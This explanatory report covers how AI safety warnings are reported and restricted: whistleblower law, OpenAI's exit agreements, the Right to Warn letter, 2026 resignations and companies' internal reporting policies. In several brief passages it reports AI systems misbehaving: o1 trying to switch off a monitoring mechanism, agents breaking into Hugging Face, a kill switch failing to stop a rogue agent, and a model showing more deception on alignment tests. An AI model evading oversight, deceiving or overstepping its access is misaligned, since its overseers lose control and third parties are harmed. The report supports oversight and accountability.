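# Reporting Channels for AI Safety Concerns, and How Warnings Have Been Restricted

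## What it takes for an AI safety warning to be heard and acted on

An AI safety warning is a report that an AI model, or the way a company tests, guards or sells it, could cause serious harm. Such harms include help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and models that escape their developers' control. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, test for these dangers before release, so their staff often learn of a problem well before anyone else could. Whether people outside the company hear of it depends on contracts, employment law and government offices, most of which were designed with other industries in mind.

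A whistleblower is a person with inside knowledge who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. Many social scientists use a definition from the researchers Near and Miceli, which covers only an organisation's members, former members and job applicants. *Social Media as a Form of Virtual Whistleblowing* objects that consultants, customers and outside auditors see wrongdoing too. This objection matters in AI because non-employees do much of the testing.

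Whistleblowers can report within the company through an internal channel (such as a manager, a hotline or the board) or outside it through an external channel (such as a regulator or legislator). A protected disclosure is a report that the law forbids an employer to punish someone for making. Retaliation is dismissal, demotion, threats or any other harm that an employer does to a person because of a report. *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide for legislators (Ganz and Koch, 2026), also lists punitive transfers, withheld training and reduced duties, which can be less obvious than dismissal.

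### Who knows, and why outsiders often do not

A developer's employees test its models and read the results. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the Institute for Law & AI's analysis of California's 2025 AI law, notes that frontier developers also frequently use contractors for safety evaluations and red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to expose its faults). Outside evaluators test a developer's models or examine its practices. Governments have their own testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute and a centre in the US Commerce Department that began as the US AI Safety Institute.

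People outside an AI company mostly see what it publishes. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which said that AI companies hold substantial non-public information about what their systems can do, how well the safeguards work and how large the risks are, and have only weak duties to share it with governments. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by a working group that the state's governor appointed, found much the same imbalance. It cited an index that in 2024 gave 14 major developers an average score of 31 per cent for openness about how they reduce risks. California, for one, has strengthened the duties to share information since the letter.

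The working group compared AI with tobacco, where manufacturers privately funded research that confirmed the harm of smoking while they paid for public statements stressing doubt. The comparison shows the harm concealment can do, but not that AI companies conceal in the same way. The group's own examples include unflattering results that developers published themselves, such as OpenAI's disclosure that its o1 model tried to switch off a monitoring mechanism in 5 per cent of runs of one test. Insiders don't see everything, and thousands of outside researchers, with a wider range of backgrounds than any company's staff, are willing to probe these models. But those researchers can't see a company's unpublished internal tests or its reasons for not publishing them.

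### The evaluation engineer and the salesman

Suppose an engineer is employed to evaluate risks at a large frontier developer in California. When she joined, she signed a confidentiality agreement that forbids her to reveal the company's non-public information. The company releases a new model with a public safety report. She finds that the report omits a test in which the model crossed the company's own danger threshold for help with biological weapons. An internal document supports her claim by recording the test, its date, the score and the threshold. The published report doesn't disclose the omission. The model has not yet harmed anyone, and she doesn't know why the company left the test out.

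A colleague in sales, also employed in California and bound by the same agreement, opens the same document. He can read the score and the threshold as well as she can, but he is less able to judge whether the test was good. The law may also treat him differently, because California's statute gives added protection to employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks.

### Where a warning can fail

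For an engineer's warning to matter, she must notice the danger, be legally free to report it, and reach someone who can understand it. The law must then protect her, somebody must investigate, and somebody must publish the finding or act on it. A failure at any of these steps can stop the warning. Studies of other industries describe a similar sequence. *Whistleblowing in financial practice* (Al-Thani and Wright, 2026) reviews banking research in which a person observes misconduct and reports it, usually internally first, and the organisation responds with a proper investigation, a poor one, or reprisals.

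Noticing a problem depends on having access to the evidence. The engineer had the document, but an outside evaluator might not have seen it. An evaluator who gets a few days with an early version of a model can pass it in good faith and miss problems that the company's own staff measure later.

Courts sometimes refuse to enforce confidentiality agreements against genuine whistleblowers, but the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* points out that these agreements can frighten people into silence even when the company would lose the case. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, warn that non-disclosure agreements can also stop evaluation organisations from taking a concern to a regulator, or even to the developer's own board.

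If she does tell someone, that person has to know what a threshold score means. In a survey of frontier-company employees by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that Koch founded, every respondent had little or no confidence that government would understand their concerns and act on them. The initiative campaigns on this subject, and worried people are probably more likely to answer such a survey, so the unanimous result is weaker evidence than it appears. It still matters, because employees who don't expect to be understood have little reason to risk their careers.

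Employees who raise concerns also risk a well-paid career. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. A foreign worker who loses the job can also lose their visa. Protection can also fail people who keep their jobs. In the initiative's appeal, *Call on AI Companies*, one insider said to expect "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Such harm is harder to prove, which makes it harder for a law to prevent.

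A recipient may also understand the report but lack the power to pursue it. California's law lets employees report a catastrophic AI risk to the state's Attorney General, but according to the Institute for Law & AI, the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken a law. By contrast, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, has awarded more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers since its programme began in 2012, according to *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025). The SEC has investigators and extensive securities rules to support that programme, and no US agency has the equivalent for frontier AI.

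Even a completed investigation can lead to no action. Scholars disagree on what counts as success. Some of those cited by Al-Thani and Wright require that the wrongdoing stopped within a reasonable time, at least partly because of the disclosure, while others require only that an investigation was opened. By the looser standard, the engineer's report could count as effective even if the model stayed on sale and its safety report was not changed.

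### Dangers that break no law

Ganz and Koch cite an estimate that whistleblowers expose 40 per cent of fraud, compared with 16.5 per cent for internal audits. But fraud is a crime, so the estimate is weak evidence of how well whistleblower laws would work for dangers that are legal.

Most whistleblower statutes protect people who report illegal conduct. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the rationale is that the public's interest in enforcing its laws justifies some interference with agreements between employers and employees. That justification is harder to state when no law has been broken, though it is hardly weaker if the danger is real. Much risky AI development is legal, so most of these statutes don't cover reports about it. In an example from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy may not be violating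 any law.

Bullock and Arnold describe a case similar to the engineer's. A routine evaluation shows that a new model can plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. The company, under pressure to keep up with its rivals, adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to bypass, and misrepresents the test results in public. Bullock and Arnold thought it highly uncertain whether any of this was unlawful, and doubted that an employee who told the government in confidence would have any remedy if the company fired her. Since they wrote in mid-2025, California has banned materially false statements by frontier developers about catastrophic risk, which may help the engineer. The ban would not apply to a company that described a danger truthfully and released the model anyway.

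Legislators will probably continue to act late. Bullock and Arnold give the example of Napster, a file-sharing service that launched in 1999, when no one was sure it was legal. Courts were still ruling on its successors in 2005.

Alternatively, the law can protect reports of danger even when no law has been broken. *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* contrasts California's general rule, which requires an illegal act, with New York's, which also accepts a serious and specific risk to public health or safety. Danger is more often a matter of judgement than a statutory violation is, and two competent engineers can disagree about the same test. Drafters therefore usually protect only a reasonable belief in a "substantial" and "specific" danger, which excludes speculative fears, including some that will turn out to be right. The engineer would have a stronger case than most under such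 a rule, because her evidence is a measured result compared with a threshold that the company set itself.

The evaluator's job can also weaken her legal protection. Lawyers call speech that forms part of a person's work "duty speech", and Ganz and Koch warn that not every state protects it consistently. If she reports a bad result, her employer can argue that she was only doing her job and so was not whistleblowing. The salesman doesn't face that argument, but he may have to explain why anyone should rely on his interpretation of a biology test.

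### What a developer may fairly keep secret

Developers have good reasons for some of their secrecy. The Institute for Law & AI observes that if the law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could obtain a rival's model weights (the learned numbers that make the model work) by hiring away one employee who had access to them. Publicly describing an unrepaired flaw also shows attackers where to look. Some test records are dangerous in themselves. The document the engineer found might include the model's answers about biological weapons, and posting it online could cause the harm the test was meant to measure.

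The California law in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) lets a developer redact parts of its safety documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* suggests how to share a warning without disclosing everything. A developer can usually publish the general nature of a risk. Details of a specific flaw should go first to those who can fix it and be published afterwards, a practice known as coordinated disclosure. The developer can share commercial secrets with a government that is able to keep them confidential. On this view, the developer's interests mainly affect how much detail to release and to whom. In the engineer's case, those interests would justify withholding the model's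 answers from the public, but they are a poor reason to keep everyone outside the company from knowing that the model crossed the threshold.

### Restriction and suppression

Restriction is any act that stops, delays or narrows a warning. Suppression is restriction meant to keep people from hearing an unwelcome warning, so whoever alleges it has to show the motive. The omission in the engineer's case is a restriction whatever the reason for it, but it may not be suppression. Perhaps the test had a fault and a corrected run came out below the threshold, or somebody published an old draft by mistake.

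Delborne (2016), in *Suppression and dissent in science*, draws a related distinction in disputes among researchers, calling any effort to discredit a contrarian claim "impedance" and reserving "suppression" for efforts that violate the accepted norms of science. Health officials who work to discredit the claim that condoms do nothing against HIV are impeding it, and few would object. Tobacco-funded researchers also impeded early work on smoking, and their conduct is now widely seen as corrupt. Resistance to a claim is therefore not enough to show that anyone acted improperly.

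Martin (1998), in *Advice for dissident scholars*, suggests checking whether others with the same record were treated the same way, and whether there is a pattern across cases in which the same powerful interest was under threat. In the engineer's case, it would be a double standard if the company had published every favorable test in the series and dropped only the unfavorable one. Gaps of the same kind in earlier reports would show a pattern. Messages discussing how the result would affect the launch date would be stronger evidence than either. Martin, who writes as an ally of dissidents, concedes that there is never final proof, and adds that people who attack dissent generally believe they are doing right. An executive can sincerely think a test was badly designed even when that view is convenient.

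If the company then fires the engineer, the case may go to OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency, which also handles many retaliation complaints. Its investigators look for a protected report, an employer who knew of it, a harmful act, and a link between the report and that act. They then test whether the employer's stated reason is a pretext. The US Department of Labor's *Nuclear & Environmental Whistleblower Digest* (2008) records a 2002 decision, Gale v. Ocean Imaging, in which the department's review board held that a worker must show the reason to be "phony" to prove pretext, and that a reason can be unjust or foolish without being phony.

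Proof that an engineer's warning about a model was suppressed would not show that the warning was correct. Delborne gives the example of paranormal research, whose proponents did face double standards, though that is no reason to accept their claims. Warnings can also disappear without anyone deliberately suppressing them. Delborne cites interviews with thirty scientists caught up in a political attack on research funded by the US National Institutes of Health. Half of them afterwards removed controversial words from their proposals, and about a quarter avoided controversial topics altogether.

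## Exit agreements, confidentiality and warnings from people who resign

An employer can't fire someone who has resigned, but it can still restrict their warnings through contracts. Confidentiality agreements usually outlast the job. Some AI companies have also asked departing employees to accept a non-disparagement clause, which forbids them to criticise the company even when they use only public facts. If the evaluation engineer resigned over the omitted test, her confidentiality agreement would bar her from describing the test, and a non-disparagement clause would bar her even from calling the published safety report inadequate.

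### How OpenAI's exit papers worked

The best evidence of how exit agreements work comes from OpenAI, because former employees gave its exit papers to the journalist Kelsey Piper. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024) described the terms on 17 May 2024. Vox published her second report, with key documents, five days later.

OpenAI sent departing employees termination papers that included a general release, in which a person gives up legal claims against the company. In a letter, OpenAI told anyone with vested equity (a stake in the company that they had already earned) that they would lose it unless they signed the release within 60 days. But in two cases that Vox reviewed, the papers expired after seven days, and OpenAI resisted requests for an extension. A representative warned one person who wanted two more weeks that not signing "could impact your equity".

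Anyone who signed the exit agreement promised never to criticise OpenAI again. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes other clauses that required the leaver to keep the agreement's terms secret "now and forever" and accept liability for all damages a breach might cause the company. Because the terms were secret, outsiders could easily assume that a former employee who stayed silent had little to criticise.

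In return, the departing employee could keep equity they already owned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

OpenAI could also pressure former employees by excluding them from share sales. Its shares don't trade on a public market, so employees can usually sell only when the company arranges a sale, known as a tender offer. When one former employee refused the first set of papers and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped saying that it could cancel his equity and wrote instead that he would be ineligible for future tender offers unless he signed. He would still have owned the equity, but might never have been able to sell it. OpenAI told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they now worked, and that it didn't expect this to change.

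### What Kokotajlo risked and what the leaders said they knew

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign its exit agreement. In a New York Times report republished by the NZ Herald, he put his vested equity at about $1.7 million, the vast majority of his net worth. He was prepared to lose all of it, though OpenAI later said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and never would. By refusing, he kept the right to state his opinion of the company and to argue from public facts, but the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined still barred him from disclosing confidential information.

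Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised the day after Piper's first report. He said the exit papers should never have contained the provision on cancelling equity, and that he had not known about it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff in a leaked message that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

The documents cast doubt on those statements. Kwon had signed a separation letter that set out the 60-day condition. Altman had signed the April 2023 incorporation papers of the company that holds employees' equity. Those papers repeated the condition, let OpenAI reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero at its "sole and absolute discretion", and let it choose who could take part in tender offers. When Vox asked how the clauses had been included without Altman's knowledge, OpenAI did not answer directly.

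Altman's signature shows that he approved the papers, but he may not have read every clause, since executives sign long documents drafted by lawyers. That explanation is less convincing for Kwon's letter, which stated the condition in plain language. Even by Kwon's account, OpenAI noticed the problem weeks before it told former employees that their equity was safe, and it told them only after the press reported the problem.

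### How OpenAI released its former staff

On 23 May 2024 OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled, and would not cancel, any vested equity, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. It also promised to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company was releasing most former employees from these clauses, except where they were "mutual", meaning that both sides had promised not to criticise each other. A CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles adds that the company would not enforce clauses against soliciting its staff or customers.

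The release left some former employees unsure what they could say. One wanted to announce that OpenAI had released them, then realised that they had still promised not to reveal that the agreement existed. They waited for permission from the company's human resources department before saying anything in public. Another, who had gone on to work at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, pointed out that the original agreement allowed changes only in writing signed by both parties. It was unclear whether an email from one party could change it.

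Both comments appear under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, which listed more than 500 former employees who might have signed non-disparagement agreements. It found only five who had publicly reported being released. It invited everyone who was free to speak to say so, which would make the silence of the others easier to notice. The list included people at the American and British government testing institutes, and the post argued that nobody could trust an evaluator who was secretly forbidden to criticise a leading developer. But the list was compiled without knowing who had signed, and several people on it replied that they never had. One commenter also doubted that such an agreement would much affect officials' work, since they already avoid criticising individual companies in public. That is probably true of speeches, but officials may have to be critical in a test report on an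 OpenAI model.

### The Right to Warn letter

Less than two weeks after the release, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* asked all advanced AI companies for broader commitments. Eleven of its thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. The four who still worked there signed anonymously, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any company to sign by name. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

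It set out four principles:

1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity and similar benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will let them raise concerns with the same recipients and with the public, provided that they protect trade secrets.
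4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth principle is the most contentious, because a company that accepted it would be agreeing to tolerate some leaks. An employee might misjudge what is safe to publish, or include information valuable to a rival in a warning. The letter partly meets this objection by saying that people should not release confidential information unnecessarily, and that they should first use an adequate anonymous process once one exists. Until then, it says, they should remain free to go to the public. It doesn't say who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed, and an employee and a company would often disagree about that.

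The signatories offered few specific allegations. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Kokotajlo had made only one in the New York Times, and suggested that the signatories' agreements might explain why. Kokotajlo said he had been told that Microsoft tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022, without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model, but later confirmed to the New York Times that Bing had used an early version of GPT-4 before the board reviewed it.

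OpenAI's response to the letter was that it valued rigorous debate and already gave employees ways to express concerns, including an anonymous hotline.

### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* describes a letter of 1 July 2024 to the chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on behalf of "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers. They had filed a formal complaint and wanted the SEC to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements illegally stopped staff from reporting risks. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms.

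The whistleblowers also gave the letter to Senator Chuck Grassley. On 1 August Grassley (2024) asked Altman for the revised agreements and the number and outcome of any SEC investigations into the company since 2023. He also asked how many employees had requested OpenAI's permission to give information to federal authorities, and whether the company had granted it, though employees should not need permission to do this. He set a deadline of 15 August.

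No SEC finding or penalty over the complaint appears to have become public. That doesn't show the complaint was wrong, because the agency can close a case without giving a reason, and OpenAI had already changed its agreements.

### Clauses that US law already overrides

The complaint relied on SEC Rule 21F-17, under which "no person may take any action to impede an individual" from telling SEC staff about a possible securities violation (quoted in Bishop, *Does The SEC's Jurisdiction Really Extend To Any Person?*). The rule expressly covers threats to enforce a confidentiality agreement. Bishop observes that its wording could apply to almost anyone, and discusses a case in which the SEC used it against financial firms that had impeded their own clients.

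The SEC can act against a company over a confidentiality agreement without identifying anyone the agreement silenced. In 2015 it acted against the engineering contractor KBR because employees could read its confidentiality wording as forbidding them to contact the agency. Holland & Knight's *Overblown?* (2022) points out that nobody had alleged a specific instance in which KBR deterred an employee, and calls the SEC's approach aggressive. For people who worry about silent deterrence, not requiring such an instance is the rule's main strength, because someone frightened off by a contract will rarely come forward to prove it. But KBR paid only $130,000, according to *Rule 21F-17 Violations*, a guide by Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, the law firm that represented the whistleblower. A fine of that size would hardly trouble OpenAI, whose value Vox put at about $80 billion in 2024.

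Rule 21F-17 would help the evaluation engineer only if the omitted test might also be a securities violation, for instance because the company had misled investors about the model. It gives her no right to talk to a journalist.

A separate federal law, section 1833(b) in CounselStack's *United States Code · Title 18*, protects people from trade-secret liability when they give a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Employers have to mention this immunity in contracts that cover confidential information. PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §1833* explains that an employer who leaves it out can't recover extra damages or legal fees from the employee in a trade-secret case. Contractors and consultants count as employees for this purpose, which is useful to outside testers.

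The engineer could therefore take the document to her lawyer or, in confidence, to California's Attorney General if she suspects a violation of the law, possibly of the state's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The immunity wouldn't cover her if she posted the document online, or if the company had acted dangerously but legally. It also doesn't excuse breaking into files. Because it protects her only from claims under trade-secret law, the company could still try to sue her for breaking her contract, although a court might refuse to enforce the contract.

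Since 2022, California law has barred most separation agreements from preventing people from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace. A non-disparagement clause must state this exception, and the employer must allow at least five business days to consult a lawyer. OpenAI's seven-day deadline would usually have met the time requirement. The law is of little use to someone who wants to criticise a lawful decision to release a risky model.

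### Why doubtful clauses still work

The former OpenAI employee who went on to work at METR later received legal advice that the whole exit agreement was probably unenforceable. When signing it, this person assumed it couldn't cover true and reasonable criticism, and didn't worry about losing money. The agreement probably still had some effect, because people who evaluate AI companies want a reputation for keeping their promises. Companies won't share confidential information with evaluators they can't trust.

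Others had more reason to be afraid, and OpenAI's threat to cancel their equity could work without being carried out. To find out whether the clause was void, they might have had to risk most of their savings in court against a far richer opponent. They had to decide within days whether to sign, and the secrecy term discouraged them from discussing it with colleagues.

The same former employee thought other pressures mattered more than the non-disparagement clause. Confidentiality agreements already covered any criticism based on what a person had seen inside a company. A company could also make a critic's life harder in ways no contract mentioned, such as by losing interest in joint research or making trouble for the critic's former colleagues. These pressures remain when a company removes its non-disparagement clauses.

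### Which companies still use non-disparagement terms

OpenAI said in May 2024 that it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former staff from existing ones unless they were mutual, so some former staff may still be bound. Anthropic said in July 2024 that it had included non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. It said it was removing the terms from its standard agreements and promised not to enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns.

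There is little public evidence either way about the other large developers. In June 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley's office was still saying that "some AI companies" had restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements that discouraged disclosures to the government, but it didn't name them. Grassley was promoting a federal bill whose protections employees could not sign away. Companies don't normally publish their exit papers, and OpenAI's became known only because people leaked them.

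### People who resigned and spoke in 2026

Several employees who left OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 publicly criticised their employers, which suggests that the change in exit terms was real. Their criticisms were mostly general.

Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February with a letter saying that "the world is in peril". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that he did not specify why he was leaving. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, which could refer to a serious breach of safety rules or to ordinary frustration with office life. The letter drew wide attention but didn't include anything a regulator could investigate.

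Zoë Hitzig, an economist, left OpenAI the same month and explained her reasons in the New York Times. OpenAI had just begun to test advertising in ChatGPT. Users had told the chatbot about their health, relationships and beliefs, and she feared that advertising would give the company a growing incentive to exploit this information. OpenAI had promised to label advertisements and keep them from influencing answers. Hitzig expected the first version to keep that promise but doubted that later ones would, so she was making a prediction rather than reporting wrongdoing. She proposed remedies, including independent oversight of how companies use people's conversations.

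Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that he accused both companies of not "acting responsibly" and of racing towards AI that could improve itself. He suggested a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

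Coxon was less hostile to Anthropic than the headlines implied. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek account of a Wall Street Journal report, says that he found the company's safety efforts sincere but had come to believe that no company could develop such systems responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. In these accounts he doesn't describe a particular failed test or broken commitment. He may have had none to report, since he worked on pretraining rather than testing for danger.

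Coxon's warning got an unusual reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making models pursue the goals their developers intend). *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger said Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* quotes Hubinger as saying that staff "really do earnestly believe" that AI could kill all humans. It also reports that in July more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. The general fear of catastrophe was therefore already public when Coxon resigned. His personal sacrifice made that fear more credible, but his thread added little new evidence about the danger.

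David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI, which he explained in *The Atlantic* on 3 October, is most relevant to the engineer's case. According to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*, he had overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model releases and helped to draft the framework OpenAI uses to judge whether a model is too risky to release. He was therefore among the people most likely to know if the company had left a bad result out of a report.

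In the press accounts of his essay, he doesn't accuse OpenAI of that. He criticized its practice of releasing systems, finding problems and then strengthening the safeguards, which he said made periodic failures inevitable. He cited incidents that were already public, including the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* adds a case in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent. He wanted developers to learn from nuclear engineering and aviation, where a single fault should not be enough to cause a disaster. Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'* reports that he also called for new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching, before anyone builds significantly more capable ones.

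Robinson said he could have stayed and fought for change, but the pace of work left almost no time for it. He had hired a public relations firm, Spitfire Strategies, to handle the attention, and said the decision to speak was entirely his own. Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate* mentions accusations that some of these public resignations are part of a coordinated campaign to build distrust of AI, which the people concerned deny. Hiring a public relations firm is weak evidence of such a campaign, and is irrelevant to whether OpenAI's safeguards are adequate.

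OpenAI answered that it was strengthening security in its testing environments, expanding its work with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring. It also said that it holds models back when it needs to slow down. The company had done so on 28 September, five days before the essay appeared, when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model performed poorly on alignment tests and showed more deception. Around the same time, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers over what the company called mishandling of sensitive information.

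## Reporting channels and safety committees inside AI companies

Most people who find a problem at work tell their employer first. *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), a commentary by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), cites 2021 SEC figures showing that three-quarters of successful whistleblowers had first reported internally. An internal report doesn't break confidentiality agreements, and it can reach people who know what a threshold score means.

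An internal report can also expose the person who makes it to retaliation. According to the same commentary, 95 per cent of the retaliation cases that the SEC documented involved people who had first reported internally. A company can't easily punish someone for a report it doesn't know about, so this figure is less alarming than it sounds.

### How OpenAI handles an internal report

The policy that OpenAI (2026) adopted on 12 January is the most detailed that any frontier developer has made public. It covers employees, interns, agents and contractors. Its general definition excludes former employees, but an appendix protects them where European law requires it.

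OpenAI sorts reports into misconduct and "AI Safety Concerns". Misconduct means breaking a law or company policy, or creating a workplace health and safety risk. An AI Safety Concern is a good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society. Examples include weak safeguards, gaps in testing and failure to follow the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for judging whether a model is too dangerous to release.

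When someone reports misconduct, the company aims to acknowledge the report within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest and assigns an investigator, who gathers documents, interviews people and then agrees on the outcome with the appropriate manager. The person who made the report gets an update within 30 days, unless there are extenuating circumstances. In some cases, including those about retaliation, the company may check on them again 30 to 45 days after closing the case.

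OpenAI responds to a safety concern with a review, which it says is not a formal investigation. The Compliance team and subject experts ask whether the right people made the decision in question with enough information. If so, Compliance can let the decision stand. Otherwise, it can take the matter to senior leaders, the internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. Compliance promises to tell the person who raised the concern when the review ends, but the two-day and 30-day targets appear only in the steps for misconduct.

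If the evaluation engineer's company used this policy, its response to her report would depend heavily on how she framed it. If she described the omitted test as a possible breach of California's ban on false statements, she would be alleging misconduct, which should lead to an investigation. If she called it a gap in the launch process, Compliance might simply confirm that the responsible executives knew about the test and had chosen to omit it. She would do well to put the legal allegation first.

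People can report anonymously through OpenAI's Integrity Line, which lets Compliance send them questions without learning their names. OpenAI says it has no access to the metadata that could identify them. A report's content might still identify its author if, for example, it describes a test record that only a few people had seen.

OpenAI treats leaking to the media as misconduct. It also treats taking documents outside its computer systems as misconduct, unless the law protects doing so. But staff may go to a regulator, the police or Congress at any time without telling the company first.

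### What OpenAI's policy leaves out

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) compared OpenAI's expanded 13-page policy with a three-page version from 2024. It found that OpenAI had significantly or partially addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. AIWI had sent OpenAI its criticisms, but OpenAI said it was already rewriting the policy, so the criticisms may not have led to the changes.

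Some of the remaining gaps matter most when a report concerns a powerful person. OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest, but the policy describes no separate route for complaints about senior leaders. It also describes no appeal process and no way for employees who disagree with an outcome to go directly to the Safety and Security Committee. AIWI notes that the policy doesn't include a commitment to the monthly updates California requires for some safety reports. OpenAI may do some of these things in practice, but employees deciding whether to report can't rely on procedures they haven't seen.

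The National Whistleblower Center, an American non-profit that AIWI quotes, warns that company lawyers who receive a complaint must act in the company's interest, not the whistleblower's. OpenAI has reduced this problem by moving the central role in handling reports from its legal team to Compliance, but its policy doesn't specify how independent Compliance is of the lawyers and executives.

### The five companies compared

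AIWI launched a campaign in July 2025 to get AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. Its open call, *AI Companies*, argues that companies lose nothing by publishing them, because the policies contain no trade secrets. OpenAI had first published its policy in October 2024. Because this followed the row over the company's restrictive agreements, Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* questioned how much of the move was public relations. Anthropic published its policy in December 2025.

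Anthropic's document covers only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks. Its broader policy on violations of law and company rules remains private. Google told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, that its code of conduct is public and that several internal policies also cover whistleblowing. Meta summarises its whistleblower policy in its code of conduct but shares the full text only with staff. When asked in 2025 why its policy was private, xAI said it "only applies to xAI employees", according to the Future of Life Institute. This is a poor reason because the public also depends on those employees being able to report a danger.

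The table below draws on the published policies, AIWI's analyses and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June 2026. "None found" means the index gave the company zero on that point.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public text | Full policy, January 2026 | Policy on breaches of its safety framework, March 2026 | Google's code of conduct | Code of conduct and harassment policy | No policy |
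| Who may report | Staff and contractors; former staff where EU law requires | Current and former staff, contractors, research partners | Staff and extended workforce | Current and former staff, contractors, research partners | Employees |
| Anonymous two-way contact | Yes | Yes | None found | None found | None found |
| Who receives reports | Compliance, for safety concerns that staff escalate | Responsible Scaling Officer | Several channels in the code of conduct | Under planned AI rules: a governance body, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk | No public text |
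| Reports about those in charge | Conflict check, no separate route in the text | Reports about the officer go to the president | Index credits a separate route | None found | None found |
| Deadlines | Two business days and 30 days, for misconduct | None found | Little credit from the index | None found | None found |
| Appeal | None found | None found | Partial credit from the index | None found | None found |

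Anthropic's route has an obvious weakness, because the Responsible Scaling Officer oversees the framework that a report accuses the company of breaking. Sending complaints about that officer to the president helps if the officer is at fault, but less if the two made the decision together. In February 2026, Anthropic revised the policy to add reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. It has also committed to internal and external reviews of how well the policy works, which AIWI called a first among frontier developers.

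### What the scores can tell an employee

The index rates each company's whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10 on 29 points. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. The differences among the top three are too small to mean much. The index gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way contact, although the Integrity Line provides it. A full score there would raise OpenAI's average to about 5.6.

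Google's score is also hard to check, because it relies on what the company told the institute about policies that outsiders can't read. A company answering a questionnaire can leave out gaps that critics would be able to find in a published policy. AIWI cites an evaluation of whistleblowing systems at more than 70 companies in the Netherlands that placed Google in the bottom three.

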